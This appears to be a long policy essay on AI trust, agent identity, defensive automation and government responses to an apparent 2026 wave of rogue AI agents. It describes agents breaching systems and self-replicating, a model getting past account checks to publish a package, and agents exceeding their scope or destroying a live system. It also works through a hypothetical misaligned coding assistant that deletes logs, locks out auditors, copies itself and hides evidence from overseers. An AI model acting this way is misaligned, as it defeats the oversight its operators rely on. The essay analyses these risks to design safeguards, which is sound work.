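Americans' opinion of AI hardly changed in the polls that allow a comparison. YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI's progress seven weeks before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and again a few days after. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) provides an earlier figure, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) provides a later one from the polling centre AP-NORC. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) provides the earlier figure on ethics. Two commercial surveys covered shopping, one described in *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents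 for Shopping* (PYMNTS, 2026) and the other by ConsumerAffairs (2026).

| Opinion among US adults | Before the admission | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 65%, 29 May–1 June | 63%, 25–27 July |
| AI is moving too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63%, February | 64%, reported in October |
| AI cannot make ethical decisions, or they don't trust it to | About 75%, 29 May–1 June | 73%, 25–27 July |
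| Open to letting AI shop for them | 70%, January | 69%, August |

The first row is the best comparison because the same pollster produced both figures. The July poll's margin of error was about 3.3 percentage points, so a 2-point fall could easily be due to chance. The other rows compare results from different pollsters or questions with different wording. For example, the August shopping question was about purchases the customer had not individually approved, while the January figure was about shopping agents more generally.

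Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also found little overall change in trust. It surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, so some answered before the admission and others after it. About 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024. But that share fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The share of people who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, and the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. These changes took place over almost two years, so the July incidents can't explain most of them.

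Distrust of AI was already growing before July. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

After the incidents, 73% of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. In a YouGov poll from before the incidents, 22% agreed that building a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. These figures can't show a trend, because being concerned about a danger is very different from being sure of it.

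YouGov asked people in Britain about AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Of those polled, 56% said the company that built and deployed the system was most to blame, and 64% wanted such companies to be legally liable for the damage. This suggests that some of the distrust may fall on developers more than on agents. No pollster appears to have asked the same question about trust in AI agents, rather than AI in general, both before and after July.

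### What businesses did

At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI said it was "consciously slowing down research", including on its latest model, Astra, to make sure it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. This was a developer's decision and doesn't show that customers were giving up agents.

Many companies had become cautious about AI agents months before the July attack. In a December 2025 survey of 250 senior security professionals (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*), 98% said that security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, added reviews or reduced the projects' scope (TechIntelPro, 2026, *Apono 2026 Report*). In April, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reported that agents had exceeded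 their intended scope at 53% of organisations. Security companies paid for both surveys and had an interest in alarming results. Without a repeat of either survey, we can't tell whether the July attack made businesses more cautious.

Websites and insurers had already begun to restrict AI before July 2026. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, mainly because the crawlers copied content without payment. That November, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising a shopping agent as an ordinary web browser. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. There seems to be no public count of how many companies paused their agents, how many sites blocked them or how many insurers excluded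 them before and after July 2026.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that the incidents caused a general loss of trust. This may be because they mostly harmed technology companies and were over within days. A rogue population would be a continuing problem and could affect anyone with a poorly protected website.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained how distrust can drive out honest sellers in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). In his example, sellers of used cars know which ones are bad, the "lemons", but buyers do not. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, which is too little for many owners of good cars, so those owners stop selling. The average car then gets worse, and buyers offer even less. Eventually there may be no good cars for sale, although plenty of buyers would have paid a fair price for one.

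A business faces a similar problem when an unknown agent asks to make a booking. Let h be the share of agents that are honest, G the gain from dealing with an honest agent and L the loss from dealing with a rogue one. Accepting unknown agents is worthwhile on average if hG is greater than (1 − h)L, which means

h > L / (G + L)

Suppose a good dealing gains 10 and a bad one costs 990. The threshold is then 990/1,000, or 99%:

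| Share of agents that are honest | Average result per dealing |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 9.95 − 4.95 = +5 |
| 99% | 9.90 − 9.90 = 0 |
| 98% | 9.80 − 19.80 = −10 |

If 1,000 honest agents and five rogue ones use a business's site, about 99.5% are honest and the business should accept them all. Six more rogue agents would bring the honest share below 99%, and the business would do better to refuse all 1,011 agents, including the 1,000 honest ones.

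Honest users may also leave, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's example. Suppose a business introduces tedious checks that fail to stop any of the five rogue agents but drive away the owners of 600 of the 1,000 honest ones. The honest share falls to 400 out of 405, or 98.8%, which is too low for unknown agents to be worth accepting.

Businesses can't observe what share of AI agents are honest, so they have to act on their own estimate. Frightening news about a small rogue population could therefore affect their decisions as much as a large population would. Whether they admit unknown agents would also depend on the task. If a bad visit costs a business no more than a good one earns, admitting them is worthwhile as long as more than half are honest. A gym might keep letting unknown agents read its timetable long after it stopped letting them change bookings.

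### How lost trust could worsen other dangers

Distrust could deprive defenders of useful tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 30 April until just before the Hugging Face attack. Respondents thought AI's greatest opportunity in security was automated defence that finds and repairs weaknesses before attackers can use them. But when asked whether people could regain control of a rogue cyber AI, 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible.

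A rogue population could turn doubts about legitimate AI agents into bans on them. If a power company stopped using AI to find flaws in its network, hostile states and criminals would still use AI to attack it. The company would also be slower to investigate a break-in without AI, which Hugging Face used in July to separate the real damage from the decoys.

People might also ignore truthful warnings from AI systems. In the bank example, a second AI system might report that the coding assistant was deleting logs. Staff who had received false warnings from rogue agents might dismiss the report, or suspect that the second system was trying to get a rival shut down. They would be much less likely to dismiss a specific warning they could check themselves, such as a report of a missing log, than one based on a subtle pattern across thousands of actions.

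Distrust could also push customers towards a few large providers that can afford audits, guarantees and lawyers. A small developer might have an equally safe agent but be unable to afford to prove it. With fewer providers, a flaw in one model would reach more banks and ministries, which would make a covert takeover easier. The remaining providers would also have more power over their customers.

### Why some distrust could be useful

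People may trust AI agents too much once the agents seem to work well. Bollinger and colleagues find that operators then review an agent's work less critically, lose track of what it has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. They did not measure this directly, but they describe a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

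Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people carry out several tasks in a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants noticed about four-fifths of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low. Regular news of rogue agents might keep people alert in a similar way, though reading about other people's agents is a weaker reminder than seeing your own fail.

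Evidence from AI users is less clear. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which could be better or worse oversight.

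Survey results are also mixed. YouGov found that 52% of daily AI users would let AI negotiate a major purchase without supervision, compared with 8% of people who never use it. People who trust AI are probably more likely to use it, so use may not have caused the trust. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 34% of daily users said they always checked AI answers against another source, compared with 15% of all adults. This is evidence against the idea that frequent users stop checking, although people may exaggerate how careful they are, and checking an answer is different from supervising an agent.

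Whether distrust helps depends on which agents it is directed at. If news of rogue agents led the bank to inspect its own coding assistant, it might discover that the assistant was weakening the bank's monitoring. But if the bank only became more suspicious of strangers' agents, it would lose some business while the assistant continued to weaken its monitoring.

### How agent identity works

An agent identity is a verifiable link between an AI agent and the person or organisation that answers for it. With a reliable identity scheme, a business would not have to treat every agent as the average one. Most proposals use digital signatures, which work roughly like this:

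1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the address of the site, the time and a number that the agent uses only once, so nobody can copy the request and send it again later.
3. The business uses the public key to check the signature.
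4. The business decides what to allow, based on who the operator is and how its agents have behaved before.

If something goes wrong, the business can block the operator or demand compensation. An agent that acts for a customer can also carry a signed permission listing who authorised it, what it may do and when the permission expires. Andrew's agent, for instance, might have had permission only to book classes for him until the end of the month.

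In the earlier example, if 99.9% of identified agents were honest, the business would gain an average of 9 from each dealing. Accepting them would therefore be worthwhile as long as checking an identity cost less than 9.

Parts of such a system existed by late 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024, and engineers began adapting it for bots and agents in 2025. In October 2025, Visa announced a scheme for shopping agents. Shapira and colleagues note that in February 2026 the US standards agency NIST started an initiative that prioritised agent identity and authorisation.

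The open internet still had no complete system for identifying agents. In August, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), listed agent identity standards among the remaining gaps. It points out that a company can set rules for all the agents on its own systems, and that companies sharing a marketplace can agree on common rules. On the open internet, agents interact with unfamiliar parties and no central authority governs them. A rogue population would also be most active there.

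Many companies could not keep track of their own agents. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they had permission to do. Some organisations had agents share credentials with broad permissions. If ten agents use one password, the records may not show which one deleted a file.

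### Stolen and borrowed identities

A rogue agent could steal an honest operator's private key, much as the July agents used other people's exposed credentials. It could also trick an honest agent into signing a harmful request with its own key. People might rent out their identities or register companies just to obtain new identities.

The lemons problem could then return among identified agents. If 11 rogue agents with stolen identities joined 1,000 honest ones, the honest share would again fall below the 99% threshold. A business might also be less careful with identified agents and let them do more. If that raised the possible loss from 990 to 9,990, the threshold would rise to 99.9%, and two rogue agents with stolen identities among 1,000 honest ones would make the whole group not worth accepting.

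Operators can limit theft by using keys that expire within minutes or by storing keys in hardware that prevents copying. Neither measure helps much if an agent is tricked, because the agent still has legitimate access to its key. Narrow permissions and spending limits would at least reduce the damage. Someone also has to cancel stolen identities quickly, and whoever can do that can also shut out honest users. This gives governments and large companies another source of power.

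Identifying the agent's owner would probably not have prevented the Australian incident. Andrew's agent was presumably using his real account, so the gym could have traced it to him. The booking software failed to check whether that account had permission to cancel someone else's place.

Misaligned deployed systems are an even harder case, because their identities would be genuine. The bank's coding assistant would have a licence, a known developer and a valid signature on everything it did. If the bank responded to a rogue population by checking unidentified agents more and identified ones less, the assistant's sabotage would be easier to hide.

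## The Welchia worm of 2003: using autonomous software against autonomous software

Checking identities can keep rogue agents out of a booking system, but it doesn't remove them from computers they have already taken over. Defenders might release their own software to find and remove them. Somebody tried this in August 2003 with Welchia, a computer worm that removed another worm called Blaster. Welchia disrupted some networks far more than Blaster had.

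### What Welchia did

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, usually without anyone having to open a file. On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a flaw that let outsiders run programs on Windows computers, and published a patch. Many owners had not installed the patch by 11 August, when the Blaster worm began to spread through the flaw. At first the number of infected computers doubled about every nine minutes, and it passed 100,000 within a week.

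Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared on 18 August. It entered computers through the same flaw as Blaster or a second one in Microsoft's web server software. Once inside, it deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and looked for more computers, all without the owners' consent.

The US Navy had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm, but the Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia arrived. Welchia infected thousands of Navy computers and nearly halted web services on 50,000 of them, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Air Canada passengers in Vancouver had to check in manually, and the worm interfered with Kentucky's systems for food stamps and child support (CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*). In September the US State Department cut off part of its network for nine hours as a precaution.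 During that time, consular officers abroad could not check visa applicants against nearly 15 million records on criminals and suspected terrorists (IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*).

Welchia removed Blaster from some computers, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many. It probably did little to end the outbreak. The number of computers spreading Blaster began to fall within eight hours of Blaster's release and kept falling for about four days, as owners patched or disconnected them. Welchia appeared after that decline had levelled off, and Blaster was still spreading a year later. Welchia also installed the patch incorrectly, which could leave a computer vulnerable and interfere with the proper version, according to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*.

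### Why a replicating defender caused harm

Welchia did most of its damage while searching for new computers to infect. Blaster had searched fairly slowly, using ordinary connection requests. Welchia sent out a rapid stream of pings, small messages that check whether a computer is there, and these clogged local networks (Weaver and Ellis, 2006, *White worms don't work*).

They also doubt that Welchia was well meant. It opened a backdoor on each computer, and they think its author installed the patch mainly to keep out competitors. But the pings would have clogged the networks whatever the author intended. Schneier (2005), in *Benevolent Worms*, argues more generally that the trouble with a worm lies in how it spreads, regardless of its payload. He was responding to simulations in which a self-spreading cure, assumed to work properly, stopped a virus after it had reached only 0.001% of a large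 network.

Computer owners usually test a patch before installing it, since a faulty patch can break other software. A worm that installs patches gives them no chance to do so. Its author can't test it on every kind of computer it will reach and may be unable to recall it if something goes wrong. It can also spread to places the author never considered. Weaver and Ellis give the example of a defensive worm that travels on a laptop from one private network to another, where it treats somebody else's critical system as a permitted target.

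A defensive worm also has trouble catching up. Weaver and Ellis simulated a malicious worm among 300,000 vulnerable computers. Once it had infected 30 of them, they released an equally fast defensive worm from a single computer. In the median of 100 runs, the defensive worm protected fewer than 3% of the computers. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If both worms grow at the same rate, the malicious one stays about 30 times as common until no vulnerable computers remain, so the defender's share is about

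1 / (1 + 30) ≈ 3.2%

Even if both worms started at the same moment, the defender would save only about half of the computers.

A rogue AI population that doubled over days would give defenders more time than Blaster did. But defenders would probably not notice it until long after it had reached its thirtieth computer. To catch up, their software would have to start with many copies or spread faster than the rogue agents.

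### RAND's options for countering a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide. He assumes that the AI is about to cause a catastrophe, so the government would accept a lot of damage to stop it. His options are nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown by any of three methods, and two kinds of AI tool:

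| Option | Intended effect | Problems and side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage the computers and power supplies the AI needs | Buildings may shield the computers, while the pulses cripple power grids and look like a nuclear attack |
| Withdrawing the routes between the internet's main networks | Most of the internet becomes unreachable | Many of the network operators are outside the United States, and the AI might set up other routes |
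| Shutting down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Most name lookups fail after about a day | The AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables | The AI spreads and coordinates more slowly | There are too many other connections, including satellites and private cables |
| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power the AI needs | They might lose to the AI, or be hard to remove afterwards |
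| "Hunter/killer AI" | AI agents find the rogue AI and delete it | They might be too weak, or escape control themselves |

Nuclear explosions look especially impractical. Each would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. An internet shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety and the defenders' own communications. It would also only contain the AI, which people would then have to remove without using the internet.

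Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. Digital vermin would need to break into computers and change themselves to survive there. Ideally, he would give them a kill switch, but he treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover and use it. Without a kill switch, the vermin could become a new rogue AI population.

Hunter/killer AI would have to break into computers, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to meet the last two requirements together, because restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it too weak to win. However, the hunter would have the large advantage that its owners could run it in well-equipped data centres, while the rogue AI would be limited to computers it could steal. This could also help the hunter overcome a head start like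 the one that defeated the defensive worm in Weaver and Ellis's simulation.

A government might use hunting agents against a rogue population that was only a nuisance, the "roaches of the internet". Nobody would set off nuclear weapons for that, but hunting agents would be cheaper and more precise. They would then cause some of the same problems as Welchia. To delete a rogue agent from a hospital's server, a hunter would have to break into the server, and a mistake there could disrupt the hospital's work. The hospital's security staff would see another unknown intruder. If the server was in another country, that country's government might see the break-in as a foreign attack.

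The hunter would also need to tell rogue agents from legitimate ones. If it inspected a million legitimate agents and misidentified 1% of them as rogue, it would delete 10,000 agents that people were relying on.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) also calls for research on ways to weaken a rogue cyber agent. Dubber and Lazar worry most about agents that armed forces build to attack power, fuel and water supplies. A robot that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a software agent can keep copying itself. They therefore recommend backup systems for essential services that work without computers. These would limit the damage a rogue agent could do, and so make it less urgent to send another AI after it.

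### How defence could reduce human oversight

Most defensive AI would operate only on its owner's network. It could still reduce human control, because attackers that work at machine speed put pressure on defenders to do the same.

Hugging Face faced this pressure during an intrusion in July 2026. In its disclosure, the company says a language model that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. At two minutes per event, one person would have needed about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks, to read the log.

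Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company, but no outside developer was watching how the model behaved. GLM-5.2 was also one of the models that could complete the whole self-copying sequence in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests, so a model that is useful for investigating rogue agents may also be capable of running them.

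Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model of their own before an emergency. It said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

The company says it used AI to detect and analyse the attack, which is different from letting AI decide how to respond. But once AI can explain an attack quickly, waiting for a person to approve the response becomes the slowest step. On 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, Aubley's *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) called for taking AI "off the leash". In August the US Army asked companies for agents that could change firewalls and repair weaknesses by themselves, because some attacks move too quickly for human analysts (SC Media, *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*, 2026).

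An AI system doing this work needs wide access and standing authority, which is permission to act without asking each time. A system that may have to disconnect any computer must have some control over all of them, and a system that cancels stolen passwords must be able to lock people out of their accounts.

In an ordinary break-in, the defenders eventually remove the intruder and can then take these powers back. If a rogue population survived at a low level, they would have no obvious time to do so, because there would always have been a recent attack. Staff who had stopped making these decisions would gradually lose the skill, and a manager who withdrew the AI's authority would risk being blamed for the next break-in.

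This last step is an inference, but the Navy's experience in 2003 shows how an emergency can make caution look like a mistake. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the Navy's network, told Route Fifty that the Navy tested patches thoroughly because faulty ones had caused trouble before. After Welchia, he wished it had released this patch two days earlier. Less testing would have helped in that case, but the danger is that people will draw the same lesson about every check that slows them down.

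### When the defender is the problem

A misaligned deployed system could benefit from this without fighting or helping the rogue agents. Suppose the bank puts the model that powers its coding assistant in charge of network defence. The model then has legitimate access to the bank's logs, passwords and security controls, whereas an outside attacker would have to break in to get that access.

During a wave of rogue attacks, an untrustworthy AI defender could lock out an auditor by reporting that someone had stolen the auditor's password. It could delete a monitoring program that it described as infected, or copy itself to another server as an emergency backup. A trustworthy defender might do the same things for good reasons, so these actions wouldn't prove that anything was wrong. The staff would also rely on the model to tell them which log events mattered.

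The bank could still switch the model off, but the threat from the rogue agents would make that harder, because doing so during an attack might leave its network undefended. Its managers would need strong evidence before taking that risk, and the model would be well placed to hide that evidence.

No public report describes a defensive AI abusing its position in this way. A human security administrator could also misuse such access, and companies already limit that danger by dividing powers among several people. But if copies of one model did all of those people's jobs, dividing the powers would give much less protection.

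### The August 2026 memorandum

In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), under which private companies will help carry out offensive cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations that defraud Americans. According to a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a federal coordination centre will run the programme under two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

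Just Security finds nothing in the memorandum that excludes AI agents, though this doesn't amount to approval. There is no public evidence that the programme has used any, but the government seems interested in them. In October, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported on documents showing that the Army was trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.

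The memorandum forbids operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. But it defines its targets broadly. A foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans qualifies as a target unless it is part of a foreign government or entirely under the direction of one. If intelligence agencies can't clearly show a link to a government, companies may treat the group as a permitted target.

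A rogue population would make that presumption riskier because attackers of unknown origin would become more common, and some might be foreign intelligence officers posing as rogue AI. A company could then attack a government's computers while believing it was pursuing criminals or stray agents. It is also unclear whether agents with no humans among them would count as a "group."

The analysis in Just Security recommends eight safeguards if the programme includes AI. They include tests on realistic simulated networks, logs that nobody can alter, a narrower list of targets, and a way for operators to restrict or shut down an agent. Much will depend on rules the government had not yet written. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* likewise concludes that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether it works.

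### Keeping speed without giving up control

Defenders can act quickly without giving an AI system broad powers. When Welchia infected cash machines at two financial institutions in 2003, the machines began searching the network for other machines to infect. Security software detected the unusual traffic and disconnected them automatically, and technicians cleaned up many of them the same day, according to *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* (Poulsen, 2003). The software could do little besides disconnect machines, it acted only on the institutions' own equipment, and staff could easily reverse what it did.

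Whether a response can be reversed matters a lot in deciding whether to automate it. In a hypothetical case, one alarm in ten is real, and waiting for a person's approval lets a real intruder do $50,000 of damage. Acting at once then saves an average of $5,000 per alarm. If a mistaken disconnection costs $2,000, false alarms cost an average of $1,800 per alarm, so automatic disconnection is worthwhile. But if the automatic response deleted a database worth $500,000, false alarms would cost an average of $450,000 per alarm, so a person should approve that response even if approval is slow.

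People could also approve the strategy in advance and leave individual actions to the AI. They would decide which actions it may take, which systems it must never touch and when its authority ends. The AI could then disconnect a hundred computers in a minute, but it couldn't give itself access to a computer that was off limits.

Patch management, which Weaver and Ellis recommend, is a better model than Welchia for removing rogue agents from other people's computers. Owners install a small program that receives and applies updates. This changes only the computers whose owners have agreed to it, and it can be faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for them. Device makers and cloud companies could distribute removal tools the same way. The main gap is neglected equipment, such as old television boxes that no longer receive updates. The last rogue agents would probably survive on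 these devices, and defenders would be most tempted to break into them.

These limits put defenders at a disadvantage. *One does not simply defend agentically*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though there are still many uses for defensive agents. An attacker may not care if an agent crashes half of the computers it enters, but a hospital has to worry about such crashes, so some attacks will succeed because the defender had to wait.

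Reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible result. If a misaligned system locks the head of security out for an hour, staff can restore the account, but by then the system may already have achieved its goal. The undo function and the activity log should therefore be outside the defensive AI's control. People should also have a simpler backup defence to switch to when they turn the AI off, because without one they may be afraid to turn it off.

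### Do organisations keep such limits?

Many of these limits are already standard on paper. The Army's August request required a master kill switch, an undo function and an automatic record of what the agents do. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026) presents a design for "governed, agentic defense" using the company's own products. But these documents describe a system the Army wanted to develop and one Microsoft wanted to sell, and they can't show whether the limits would last through months of attacks.

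Evidence from agents in ordinary use is less reassuring. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey and Anthropic's figures on its coding agent suggest that agents often exceed their limits and that users loosen permissions as they get used to the agents. But neither source covers what happens to powers that an organisation grants in an emergency, and there seems to be no public study of that.

Hugging Face is a more encouraging example because it responded to a machine-speed attack partly by getting a person involved sooner. After the intrusion, it improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes on any day of the week. But this was one company's response to one attack that lasted a few days, and a rogue population could keep attacking for years.

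Organisations could make an AI's emergency powers expire unless a person decides, perhaps every month, that it still needs so much access. Over the years a busy security team might start to renew the powers out of habit, so someone outside the team should make the decision.

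## Government responses in late 2026: rogue AI as a reason for central control

A government trying to suppress a rogue AI population might want to decide who can rent computers, open online accounts or run AI models. These powers would help against the rogue AIs, but they could also help a ruler or a company escape the usual checks. Governments get used to emergency powers and are harder to restrain than a company's security team. By early December 2026, governments had responded to the summer's break-outs mainly with voluntary commitments, so this danger was still largely hypothetical.

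### What governments did after the summer

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) also treats the accord as Washington's response to recent safety failures.

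The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Its text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". On 3 December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

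In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, which he hopes to negotiate during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that his main reason was that companies had begun using AI to build their next models. In September, Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* had reported that he wanted rules to prevent the spread of rogue AI. That was the reporters' description, and the parts of his speech they quoted were about global standards for advanced AI in general.

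On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

An older binding measure, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, but no final rule seems to have followed. The same year, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

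| Measure | Main concern | What it controls | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord and its deadlines | Unsafe models, including ones that hack other systems | Development and deployment | No |
| Manchester Compact | AI that improves itself without human direction | Development and deployment | Only a proposal |
| Paris Call | Serious AI incidents | Testing and reporting | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Large-scale risks from general-purpose models, among others | Deployment | Yes |
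| US cloud rule, proposed in 2024 | Foreign hackers and foreign AI training | Computing power | It would if adopted |

None of the three new measures restricts who can rent computing power or requires agents to have a verifiable identity. It also seems that no national law passed since July gives a government new powers to shut down AI systems or makes people register their agents. Other official steps were investigative. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

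### Why the checks would have to cover everyone

A rogue population needs computers to run on, and will often need accounts and money too. An incident that Anthropic disclosed shows how a few routine checks can hinder an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a hacking exercise. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude tried to get money for a phone number and failed. It then found a free email provider and completed the registration another way. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the exercise.

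The checks slowed Claude down, but it needed only one lenient provider to get past them. Providers also don't know which of their customers are rogue agents. An effective scheme therefore has to check every customer of nearly every provider, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and stalking victims.

Cloud companies would check their customers much as banks do, by verifying who was renting their processors, keeping records, and reporting suspicious use. Small customers might be exempt, since a student renting one processor for an hour poses a much smaller risk than someone renting a thousand.

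These checks could be useful even if imperfect. In the example based on Crawley and Tanaka's equation, defenders had to remove more than a fifth of the population in each interval to shrink it. If customer checks halved the agents' success rate, that threshold would fall to a tenth.

However, customer checks would do little about agents on hijacked computers, whose owners have already passed any check. The household devices that Zhou and Freeman tested do not need a cloud account. Strict checks could therefore make a population smaller and slower but push it onto neglected equipment, where it would be hardest to remove. A government that kept adding checks until no agents remained might have to keep adding them indefinitely.

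### Who else could use these powers

With a register of everyone who rents computing power, a government could also see which newspapers, opposition parties and researchers depend on which providers. If officials could cut off customers on suspicion of hosting rogue agents, they could cut off a newspaper the week before an election. The newspaper would have trouble proving its innocence, especially if the evidence was secret. Even an honest investigation might not finish before the vote.

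*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why AI could make it easier to seize power. People who want to overthrow a government, or stay in office illegally, have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems could do much of their work without refusing. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or if a small group has exclusive access to the most capable ones.

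A rogue AI population could give a group that wants to control access to powerful models an excuse to do so. The group could argue that only a few trusted organisations should run these models because others might let them escape. The argument would be partly true, which would make it harder to oppose.

Companies could benefit too. The accord's six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. If a later law adopted those standards, smaller rivals would have to meet requirements that their largest competitors had helped write. This might still be the best way to get competent standards, since these companies know the most about the models.

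A misaligned deployed system could gain the same powers without a coup. Nobody could review millions of customer applications by hand, so a government would probably use AI to screen them. If the screening system was misaligned, it could approve accounts for copies of itself and accuse the researchers investigating it of hosting rogue agents. If it also had the standing authority that some defenders already want to give AI on their own networks, it could cut the researchers off immediately. A covert takeover would normally require systems in many separate organisations, but a central register with a shutdown switch would put much of the necessary power in one place.

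### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known argument for very broad control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white, for beneficial inventions, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a few household materials. Most people would never make one, but among billions a few would, and they would destroy cities.

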